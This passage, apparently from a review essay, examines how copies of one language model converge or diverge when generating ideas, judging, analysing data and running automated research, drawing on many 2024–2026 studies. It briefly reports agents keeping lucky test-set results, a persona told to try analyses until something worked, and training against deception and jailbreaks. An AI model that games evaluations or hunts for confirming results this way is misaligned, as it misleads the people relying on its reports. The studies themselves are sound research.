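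It is also unclear why the copies chose the center. He and colleagues suggest that the model did not consider where the others would begin, but they acknowledge that it may have a habit of picking midpoints. They tested one model, well behind the best models of late 2026, with one prompt template. A stronger model might foresee the crowd at the center, but its copies could then all move to the same corner. Telling each copy to maximize its own payoff may also have mattered, because a copy told to maximize the group's total would have had more reason to start somewhere unusual.

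The task was fairly easy because nearby cells usually have similar payoffs, so a copy that hears about a good region can move there and improve from there. Adding more peaks did not make slow networks do any better in this experiment, but even a map with eight extra peaks is simpler than a problem in which three choices have to change together. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that dense groups do best on smooth problems, while sparser ones do better as problems become more rugged. Bernstein and colleagues likewise did not expect breaks to help on smooth problems, which need little exploration.

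Experiments with language model agents on other tasks give mixed results. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had agents play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Groups whose contacts changed over time did better than fully connected groups. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where agents wrote research proposals, dense communication reduced the variety of ideas. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), however, accuracy improved most in fully connected and hierarchical groups. The finding that better-connected networks did no harm therefore needs further tests before it is extended to open-ended research.

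Fifteen rounds may also be too few for sparse networks to show an advantage, since they overtook denser ones late in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. But a longer game would probably have changed little, because the copies were so close together by the end. The extra rounds, played after the copies had gathered, would also have made the network's measured effect even smaller, since it is averaged over all rounds.

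The remedy may be harder to apply outside the game, because researchers have no list of every possible choice like the one the coordinates provide in advance. A planner would also need that list, but could spread sixteen agents more evenly than random choice does by dividing the grid into sixteen equal squares and assigning one agent to each. Random choice leaves almost six of those squares empty on average.

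## Experiments on agreement and variety among language model agents

In the search game, the copies' crowding was easy to see because every choice was a cell on a map. Research ideas have no coordinates, so testing whether a hundred copies would propose the same study requires first deciding when two texts express the same idea. Much of the disagreement over how alike language models are comes from making that decision differently.

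### How alike separate answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a social media motto. Each model answered each request 50 times without seeing its other answers. The researchers measured the similarity of the answers with an embedding model, which places texts with similar content close together. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models once wrote the same motto word for word.

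Randomly paired answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They had a language model sort answers by their main idea, then compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 percent exceeded 0.8 (32 percent with another sorting method). The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the random pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

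Human answers to the same requests would be a better baseline, but neither group has them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received.

One request was for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave it to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and about 80 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a pattern in their training data. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. This suggests an easy way to start a population of copies on different ideas. Instead of asking a hundred copies for one idea each, a laboratory could ask one copy for a long list and give each of the others a different item.

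Rewording the request also made the most common idea less dominant. Its share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of classifiable answers when the prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asked it to avoid what most models would say. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Such prompts may mostly shift copies of the model among ideas it would have had anyway.

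In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. With thousands of comparisons, some new ideas probably exceeded that threshold by chance, and the model was much weaker than today's. But the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model kept generating, as one would expect if its stock of plausible ideas was limited.

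Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used 11,683 published papers as a human baseline. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it and asked nine models to propose a new idea from those works' titles and abstracts. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified every idea, including its own, by the gap it addressed and the method it used. Only 12 percent of the human ideas mainly aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 percent of the models' ideas.

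They also computed a score that is 1 if ideas are spread evenly over the seven kinds of gap and 0 if all are of one kind. The human papers scored 0.93, and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. The model used in the search game, gpt-oss-120b, scored lowest, so copies of a higher-scoring model might have crowded less in that game.

The task probably exaggerates the difference. The prompt told the models to find gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, and researchers may have had many unpublished bridging ideas. Still, only a large distortion could turn 12 percent into 47. Comparing many human teams with one model is also the relevant comparison for a laboratory that replaces its teams with copies of one model.

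### How many opinions a thousand copies are worth

Copies of a model that propose different ideas may still make the same mistakes when they judge them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

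Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would lead people to the same answer too. But if more accurate models also share more of their mistakes, replacing copies of one model with a mixture of the best models will help less as the models improve.

Averaging many judgements removes the errors that differ between copies and leaves the ones they share. Suppose that each copy's estimate has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (rho). The error of the average of N estimates then has variance

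σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of independent estimates would have variance σ² divided by their number, so N copies are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the formula that reduced a hundred studies with a correlation of 0.2 to 4.8. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies count as about 3.3 independent estimates, and no number of further copies would bring the figure above 3.34.

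In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer among 100 people, but people disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

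The formula is about averaging and can mislead when a single success is enough, as when a laboratory needs just one copy to find a proof or a working drug. Suppose copies solve half of a set of problems on average and the correlation between two copies' results is 0.3. This could come about in at least two ways:

- The copies solve half of the problems 77 percent of the time and the other half 23 percent of the time. A thousand copies will then solve practically all of them at least once.
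- The copies always solve 15 percent of the problems, never solve another 15 percent, and have an even chance on the rest. A thousand copies will then solve 85 percent.

Treating the thousand copies as 3.3 independent ones would predict 90 percent, which is wrong in both cases. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often every copy fails, which is the number that matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the same for groups of different models. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2 percent of 330 competition mathematics problems, over twice the rate their pairwise correlations predicted, although that is only 17 problems.

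A single success is also useful only if somebody recognizes it. On a mixed set of easier questions, the best of 15 models was right on 92.3 percent, and at least one model was right on 96.7 percent. Chen tested four programs that tried to pick the right model for each question, and they did almost no better than the best single model. A proof checker would solve this problem for mathematics. Without such a check, a population has to rely on its members' judgement, and the formula applies again.

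### Groups that settle on a word

The models in these studies didn't see one another's answers, so only shared priors or features of the questions could make their answers alike. To study the effect of contact, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had copies of a model play a naming game. In each population of 24 copies, two at a time were picked at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see the letters and scores from its last five turns but was not told that it belonged to a group.

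With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter within about 15 rounds. The fourth and oldest model took longer. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no clear preference. A small minority that always gave a different letter could get the rest to adopt it.

Members of the same team then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words, given every possible memory of its last five turns, and used these probabilities to simulate populations, including groups of thousands. Groups sometimes amplified single agents' initial preference, sometimes developed a preference where single agents had none, and could also reverse a preference. For example,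 single agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

A reversal is possible because only an agent's first choice reflects its starting preference. After that, its choices depend on what it remembers. A model might open with the first word 60 percent of the time, yet switch to the second word after a mismatch more readily than it switches back. In a small group, a few chance matches decide the outcome before this asymmetry has much effect, but in a large group chance averages out and the asymmetry determines which word the group adopts.

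As a result, outcomes became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60 percent of the time in groups of three, 72 percent in groups of ten, 98 percent in groups of a hundred, and almost always in groups of a thousand.

A naming game is weak evidence about research because it rewards agreement and has no right answer. In the second study, a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, so an agent does best by choosing the word it expects most of its partners to choose. A word's expected score rises as more agents use it, whereas an extra chemist in Kitcher's example adds less when more chemists already use the same method. The game also provides no evidence that could show the group to be wrong. Agents that agree quickly on a letter are following their prompt, and they might behave differently if they had to find out which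 of two drugs works.

Where a laboratory does reward agreement, for instance by having copies review proposals until they reach a consensus, the result on group size may be a reason to use several small panels that don't communicate. Based on the figures for GPT-4o, ten separate groups of three would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one that settled on the less favored word, compared with 17 percent for ten groups of a hundred.

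### Research proposals written by groups

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports experiments with a more realistic task. Small groups of agents, usually three, discussed one of 20 topics in machine learning and then wrote a research proposal with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting, producing 1,000 proposals per setting. Most of the agents were copies of DeepSeek-V3.

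The main measure of variety was the Vendi score. To compute it for n proposals, one puts the similarity of every pair in a table, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ_i, which show how much of the total lies in each independent direction. The score is

exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is 1 if all n proposals are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets and agreed with the score's ranking 87 percent of the time.

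The score is good for ranking sets but doesn't count ideas. Fifty proposals that all had a similarity of 0.8 to one another would score only 3.5, even if no two expressed the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that different ideas on one topic can easily be that similar. A score of about 3 for a topic, which is typical of these experiments, therefore doesn't mean that fifty discussions produced only three ideas.

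The researchers looked for causes in the model, the agents' assigned roles, and the way the agents communicated. They argue that models with more alignment training (training to behave as people want) produce less varied ideas. In one comparison, GPT-5.1 scored 1.66 per topic and DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.09. When the agents played first-year doctoral students, however, the two models scored 2.87 and 2.76, so the difference depends heavily on the setting.

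Roles mattered more. The table shows variety across all topics combined and quality ratings out of ten from DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the proposals.

| Roles in the group | Variety | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A senior expert leading junior colleagues | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Several levels of seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
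| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The students' proposals were the most varied and the most workable, but scored about half a point lower in overall quality than those of the experts from different fields. Surprisingly, the groups built to combine different expertise produced the least varied proposals. Their titles repeated a few phrases, such as "multi-scale modeling", while the students' titles covered a wider range of topics. This fits Chen, Zhao and Cohan's finding that models tend to connect things.

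The researchers blame authority. In groups with a leader, collaborators opened with agreement in about 61 percent of the discussions and with an objection in fewer than 1 percent. But groups with a leader ranked second in the table, ahead of groups without distinct roles, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. When the researchers scored each topic separately in a later test, groups without distinct roles ranked ahead of groups with a leader.

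At the third level, increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the average score per topic only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. The researchers then varied what each agent could read. In one arrangement, called blind writing, each agent wrote down its ideas before reading anyone else's. In another, agents talked in small subgroups that changed every round. Blind writing produced the most variety at the start of the discussion, while agents in subgroups recovered variety midway and criticized one another more. The researchers conclude that both arrangements preserve variety, with only modest differences in judged quality.

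The more detailed results support this only in part. With GPT-5.1, blind writing scored 2.53 per topic, compared with 1.66 for the standard discussion. A third arrangement, in which all agents read everything and spoke in turn over several rounds, scored 2.82. DeepSeek-V3 agents in the role of senior researchers also produced more varied proposals with full visibility than with blind writing, on all 20 topics. So hiding the agents' ideas from one another can't be the whole explanation. The detailed quality ratings compare roles, not ways of communicating, so it is unclear how blind writing itself affects quality.

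Small differences in these scores are also somewhat suspect. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found more variety at both 0.3 and 1.0 than at 0.7. There is no obvious reason why lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 should increase variety. The gaps were 0.3 to 0.5 points, about as large as the difference between blind writing and full visibility.

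The design also limits what the study can show about shared results, because the 50 discussions on a topic had no contact with one another. News of a result therefore could not have made their proposals alike. If discussion reduced variety, it led each group separately toward the same favorite ideas. Shared priors would then be the underlying cause, and conversation would have strengthened them.

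Mixing models is one way to change the priors. Student groups of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 per topic, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test with five topics, mixing models helped the experts from different fields but not the students. On balance, these results favor mixed groups, at least for producing ideas.

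### Analysts who disagree about the same data

Copies of a model can also disagree a great deal. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate, and left every other decision to them. One of the three hypotheses was that soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty-nine human teams had already tested it on the same data, and 20 had found significant evidence of bias. The AI analysts worked separately, and another AI checked their methods, passing 3,303 of 4,946 analyses. Even among these, the analysts often disagreed on whether the data supported a hypothesis, and their estimates for a question about television news ranged from negative to positive.

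This is compatible with the evidence that copies produce similar output, because an analysis involves many choices while a metaphor involves one. If an analysis has 20 steps and each copy has a 90 percent chance of making the usual choice at each step, only about 12 percent of the copies will make the usual choice throughout. Copies with strongly shared habits can therefore produce many different analyses, though most will differ from the usual one in only a few places.

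The study varied its analysts by using four models and five personas, and both affected the results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical persona and the one most eager for confirmation. Most of that difference came from the two personas instructed to look for support, one of which was openly encouraged to try analyses until something worked. Telling the analysts only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Copies of a single model with neutral instructions would presumably have varied less than the headline figures suggest.

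*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) traces how such differences develop. Agents with opposing personas ran ten new analyses in each round, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Their results were nearly identical in the first round in all four subject areas, then diverged as agents with different personas chose different kinds of analysis. At the end, the agents chose which result to report. In every area, the reported results suited the agents' personas better than their average result from the tenth round did.

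This kind of spread is more useful to a laboratory as a warning than as a way to explore. A single analyst would have reported one estimate, while a thousand show how much the answer depends on debatable choices. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the whole range of results together with the prompts that produced them. The spread is much less useful for exploration because all the analysts ask the same question of the same data. For example, a hundred copies could disagree about what a set of protein studies shows without any of them investigating mitochondria.

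A laboratory can estimate how much of the spread in results is due to chance by running the same instructions many times. If copies with the same instructions disagree as much as copies with different ones, the instructions add little to the spread. If the results do vary with the instructions, someone can look for the choice responsible, such as which players an analyst left out, and judge whether it was a good one.

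Choosing what to report adds bias without adding evidence. An agent told to support a hypothesis may explore analyses that others would have skipped, but it is also unlikely to abandon the hypothesis when the results go against it. Transient diversity requires both exploration and a willingness to abandon hypotheses. A laboratory could keep the exploration and avoid these problems by giving personas only to the agents that explore, having them hand over every analysis they ran, and leaving the conclusions to agents that have not been told to support a hypothesis.

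## Teams of AI agents doing research

Assigning research directions to a team of AI copies takes almost no effort. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested this on a real research problem. The team with assigned directions did much better than the one without, but a follow-up with more runs did not find the same benefit.

### Nine copies and a shared forum

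The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only labels from a less capable one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

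PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with true labels − weak model)

Each term is a model's accuracy on test questions. Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if it were trained on true labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70 percent using the weak model's labels has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Each copy worked in its own computing environment, posted its findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code.

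The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions, including lucky random seeds. When the researchers tried the best method on new data, which is a fairer test, it scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. Anthropic says the code score is still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse.

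The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 on the original task. Nobody seems to have tested the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get a strong enough signal from the production model, and they don't think the failure is fundamental.

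### With and without assigned directions

In the team that reached 0.97, each copy had its own vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, with no assigned directions, improved more slowly and ended at a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

To measure how widely each team was searching, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, distillation or self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). They then computed the Shannon entropy of the team at each moment:

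H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of agents working on family i. If seven of nine agents work on self-training and two work on distillation, the shares are 0.78 and 0.22, and the entropy is 0.78 × 0.36 + 0.22 × 2.17, or about 0.76 bits. The table gives other cases. Its last column is 2^H, the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

| How nine agents are spread | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of families |
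|---|---|---|
| One on each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Five, two, one and one | 1.66 | 3.2 |
| Seven and two | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| All nine on one family | 0 | 1 |

The undirected team's entropy collapsed quickly as its members gathered on a few families, self-training among them. The directed team stayed spread out.

Entropy depends on how someone groups approaches into families. Two agents that both work on self-training may be doing quite different things, and an approach that nobody anticipated counts as "other". A bigger weakness is that the score comparison had only one team of each kind, so some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.69 could be luck.

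The collapse itself is easier to believe, because something similar happened during development. The researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before the agents ran any experiments. The pool was heavily skewed toward a few directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Agents that worked from the pool made much less progress, though the skew was only part of the reason. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing time they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

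### Same start or same news?

This design can't show why the undirected team converged on self-training. All eighteen agents were copies of one model, and both teams had a forum. The undirected copies may have preferred self-training from the start, or they may have begun with different approaches and switched after one of them posted a good result. Assigned directions could have helped in either case. Distinguishing these explanations would have required a third team with neither directions nor a forum.

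The skewed pool suggests shared priors, since Claude wrote it before there were any results to share. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, independent reruns of the same research task converged on the same strategies and even the same failures, which also suggests shared priors. But reruns would also converge if the task rewarded only one strategy, so the reruns aren't conclusive evidence.

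Nothing in the April study suggests that sharing did harm. During development, Wen and colleagues compared three ways of giving agents access to each other's findings: searching a database by keyword, querying it through a more flexible remote search tool, and copying every finding into each agent's working environment. Copying worked best, apparently because agents came across useful findings they wouldn't have known to look for. These comparisons were informal, and all three methods let agents read everything if they asked for it. The results are evidence against making findings hard to reach, but they don't show whether a team would do better with a period of no contact.

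### Taste or just diversity?

One argument against automated research is that models lack what researchers call "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues reply that if results are the only measure of taste, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Their example is a method that estimates the probability that each label is correct, which sounds elegant but might do worse in practice than simple self-distillation. Anthropic adds in its announcement that a large volume of ideas may compensate for poor taste, in which case reliable evaluation becomes the scarce resource.

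Agents could make up for weaker taste by trying more ideas, if each try is quick and inexpensive. Suppose a researcher with good taste picks a working idea one time in five and an agent does so one time in a hundred. The researcher needs about three tries for an even chance of success, and the agent needs 69. In the April study, a training run took less than two hours and an agent cost $22 an hour, so 69 tries would cost at most about $3,000. But nobody could afford to run 69 two-year studies of Parkinson's patients.

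The arithmetic also assumes that the proposals are different. If 69 proposals contain only five distinct ideas, the chance that one of them works is about 5 percent. Making more proposals can compensate for weaker research taste only when the agents are diverse, and running many copies of one model doesn't guarantee diversity.

### The follow-up with a newer model

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents devise training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Its score was the share of the original model's gap to perfect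 behavior that it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The agents shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard.

For jailbreaks, the researchers ran three types of team seven times each. The first type had no starting idea. In the second, all five agents began with the same idea from a human safety researcher, and in the third, each agent began with a different one. The researchers measured entropy over eight families of methods, so the maximum was 3 bits.

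Starting with five different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a single shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the diversity of ten methods from one family and one from another. The starting ideas didn't improve the scores either. Teams without any finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

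This result may differ from April's for several reasons. April's gap may have been partly luck, since it came from one run of each type, and the later experiment's seven are much better evidence. The seeds also differed. April's agents got a vague direction and had to find their own ideas within it, while the later agents got a finished proposal and were told to implement it faithfully, improve it, and drop it if something else clearly won. A shared leaderboard makes it obvious when something else is winning. One family may also really be best for jailbreaks, in which case a team loses little by settling on it early.

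Across the ten problems, agents mostly settled on whatever method dominated the published literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This looks like a shared prior, which the shared survey will have strengthened. But the agents weren't locked in, because on jailbreaks and one other problem they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better. At least one agent had kept trying the alternative, and the copies in the lock-in example needed only one of them to do the same.

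The average team reached about 80 percent of its final score in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues describe this as the exploratory phase, but early gains tend to be the easy ones whatever a team is trying. They also found no correlation between how broadly agents explored and how well they did.

In another test of sharing results, on sycophancy, a team with no forum closed 17.1 percent of the gap, compared with 23.3 percent for the usual setup. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than these two figures do. The forum's benefit is therefore uncertain, though there is no sign that isolation helped.

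The follow-up also had more success near production scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a safety audit to 65 percent. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent.

### Populations that evolve separately

Evolutionary systems build variety into the search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a language model rewrite programs, scores the results automatically and draws on a database of earlier programs for the next round. To keep the search diverse, it combines island populations with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, according to *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The islands are populations that evolve separately and exchange programs only occasionally, so a good program on one island can't immediately displace everything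 on the others. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best one of each kind, so a short program survives if it beats the other short ones, even when a long one scores higher.

Wen and colleagues advise against relying on this kind of search. They grant that it can keep variety up by giving extra weight to neglected directions with poor scores, but they object that it judges each idea by its score alone. If a promising method scored badly because a setting made the training unstable, an evolutionary system might abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent could read the training logs, fix the setting and try again. They also expect agents, unlike fixed rules for choosing ideas, to improve as models improve.

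This is a good argument for having agents run the experiments, but variety still needs protection. An agent that can diagnose a failed run may still never start on a neglected direction, as their own undirected team showed. A laboratory can have both diagnosis and variety by placing log-reading agents in separate populations.

How much contact the populations should have is a question that Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, tested with a system called EvoDiverse. It runs two populations. The "cold" one keeps mostly its best candidates, and the "hot" one is more tolerant of weak ones. Now and then the system picks a candidate from each and swaps them with probability

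min(1, exp(−ξ(β_cold − β_hot)(h_hot − h_cold)))

where h is a candidate's error, β is how strictly a population selects, and ξ is a number the system adjusts to keep swaps reasonably frequent. If the hot candidate is better, the swap always goes ahead. If it is worse by enough to make the exponent −1, the swap goes ahead 37 percent of the time. Good discoveries therefore reach the cold population, and strong candidates don't flood the hot one and end its exploration.

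One task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Every arrangement of agents used the same language model and had 1,000 attempts.

| Populations | Best sum of radii | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two, with frequent migration | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two, with no contact | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| Two, with controlled swaps | 2.546 | 0.78 |

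Frequent migration made the two populations nearly identical, as one would expect if sharing results destroys variety. The isolated populations stayed varied but had the worst result. They couldn't build on each other's discoveries, and each had only half the budget. EvoDiverse's controlled swaps gave the most variety and the best packing. But only EvoDiverse had one strict population and one tolerant one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact.

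Results on the other tasks were more mixed. When the systems searched for equations that fit scientific data, EvoDiverse found the most accurate ones in all four sciences tested. When they searched for molecules predicted to block an enzyme, EvoDiverse's ten best candidates averaged 0.74 on one enzyme, compared with 0.66 for a single population. On a second enzyme, EvoDiverse and the single population tied at 0.82, while two isolated populations reached 0.85. Making a single population's output more random by raising the model's sampling temperature gave the worst results on both enzymes.

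### Who gets to see the leader

Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) say in *SWARMRESEARCH* that coding agents left to work for hours converge on one approach and then refine it. They think teams with a shared memory do the same, because every agent that sees a better solution drops its own direction to improve on that one. In their system, a search agent can see only the line of work it is extending. A "Shepherd" agent reads summaries of all the work and decides which earlier solution each new agent should start from.

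Virk and colleagues compared SwarmResearch with CORAL, in which four agents share a memory, on 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and competitive programming. All agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a budget of $50 per task. SwarmResearch did better on ten tasks, tied on two and did worse on three, though some of the differences in mathematics were tiny. Its typical attempt changed 3.2 times as many lines of code as CORAL's, which Virk and colleagues take as a sign that its agents tried new approaches instead of adjusting old ones. But lines changed measure variety only indirectly, since two agents could rewrite a program in the same way. Each system ran only once per task, and the systems differ in much more than what each agent can see, so the result can't be attributed to SwarmResearch's limits on what agents see alone.

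The same experiments lend some support to Wen and colleagues' case against evolutionary search. With the same model, the evolutionary system EvoX did worse than SwarmResearch on 12 of the 15 tasks. But EvoX spent about half as much money, and Virk and colleagues say it does better with GPT models.

The Shepherd has roughly the job of Kitcher's philosopher-monarch, but it did the job poorly without detailed instructions. It would keep a few approaches open, then move every agent to the leading one. It also tended to tell search agents exactly what to try, which made their ideas less diverse, so Virk and colleagues told it not to. A planner that runs on much the same model as its workers can become the bottleneck.

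How widely to search also depended on the problem. In a separate test with a weaker model, Virk and colleagues tried five ways of splitting 60 attempts between parallel agents and successive rounds. The best split ranged from five agents for twelve rounds to twenty agents for three rounds, depending on the task. Thirty agents for two rounds was never best. On four of five tasks, a planner that could widen or deepen the search as it went beat the best fixed split.

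In one longer run, the largest single gain came from an agent that started afresh. The task was to make a language model generate text faster without losing much accuracy. Many agents had worked on loosening the rule for accepting draft text when the 23rd went back to the original program and tried processing several texts together. The final program ran 4.6 times as fast as ordinary generation, compared with 2.3 times for CORAL. But processing texts together was already standard in existing software. The attempts that seemed new to the literature did badly, and Virk and colleagues say their system doesn't make the underlying model more creative.

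Agora, by contrast, is a public record in which agents can read every result, failure and untested idea. Zhang and colleagues had 13 agents use it for nearly twelve days to set the weights of a new language model by borrowing from 141 existing ones, without training it. They did not assign tasks to individual agents. The agents lowered the model's error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte, compared with about 1.0 for a conventionally trained model of similar size.

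The first 18 scored attempts, all within the first day, achieved 98 percent of that improvement. The next 1,106 mostly refined the same idea, and one line of work attracted most of the effort. The search narrowed even though at least eight of the agents' accounts alternated between Claude Opus 4.7 and two GPT models. Models from different companies may share enough priors to explain the narrowing, but the result suggests that mixing models won't keep a team working on different ideas if every agent can see the leader.

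On the sixth day, the researchers added displays that showed which ideas were crowded. They also told eight of the agents to look elsewhere if one cluster of ideas held more than 30 percent of the activity. Within hours, an agent had its first success with a part of the model that the others had neglected, and another agent soon used it to set a new record. Over the following days, the record improved only very slightly, from about 1.904 to 1.899. There was no second team that carried on as before, so nobody can tell whether the change caused the improvement. The measure of crowding also depended heavily on the similarity threshold. The largest cluster held over a third of the activity at the threshold the researchers chose, but would have held about 8 percent at the system's default.

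*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,469 experiments over 27 days. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared a leaderboard while designing systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The entropy of their choices fell from 2.8 to 0.8 as they converged on one way of processing video. It then rose to 3.8 when their prompts, which included a quota for diverse proposals, pushed them to explore again.

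Li also measured how differently the two agents chose, on a scale from 0 for identical habits to 0.69 for no overlap. The difference reached 0.48 when the second agent became active, then shrank to about 0.13. This is consistent with a shared leaderboard making agents with different priors choose more alike. But the evidence is poor. Software faults affected most of the experiments, and 78 percent have no reliable record of which agent proposed them. The paper reports a best score of 0.9245 for the whole campaign, but 0.985 for the agents' first 50 experiments after the last fault was fixed. Since no team worked without the diversity quota, its effect on the final result is unknown.

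### Narrowing late

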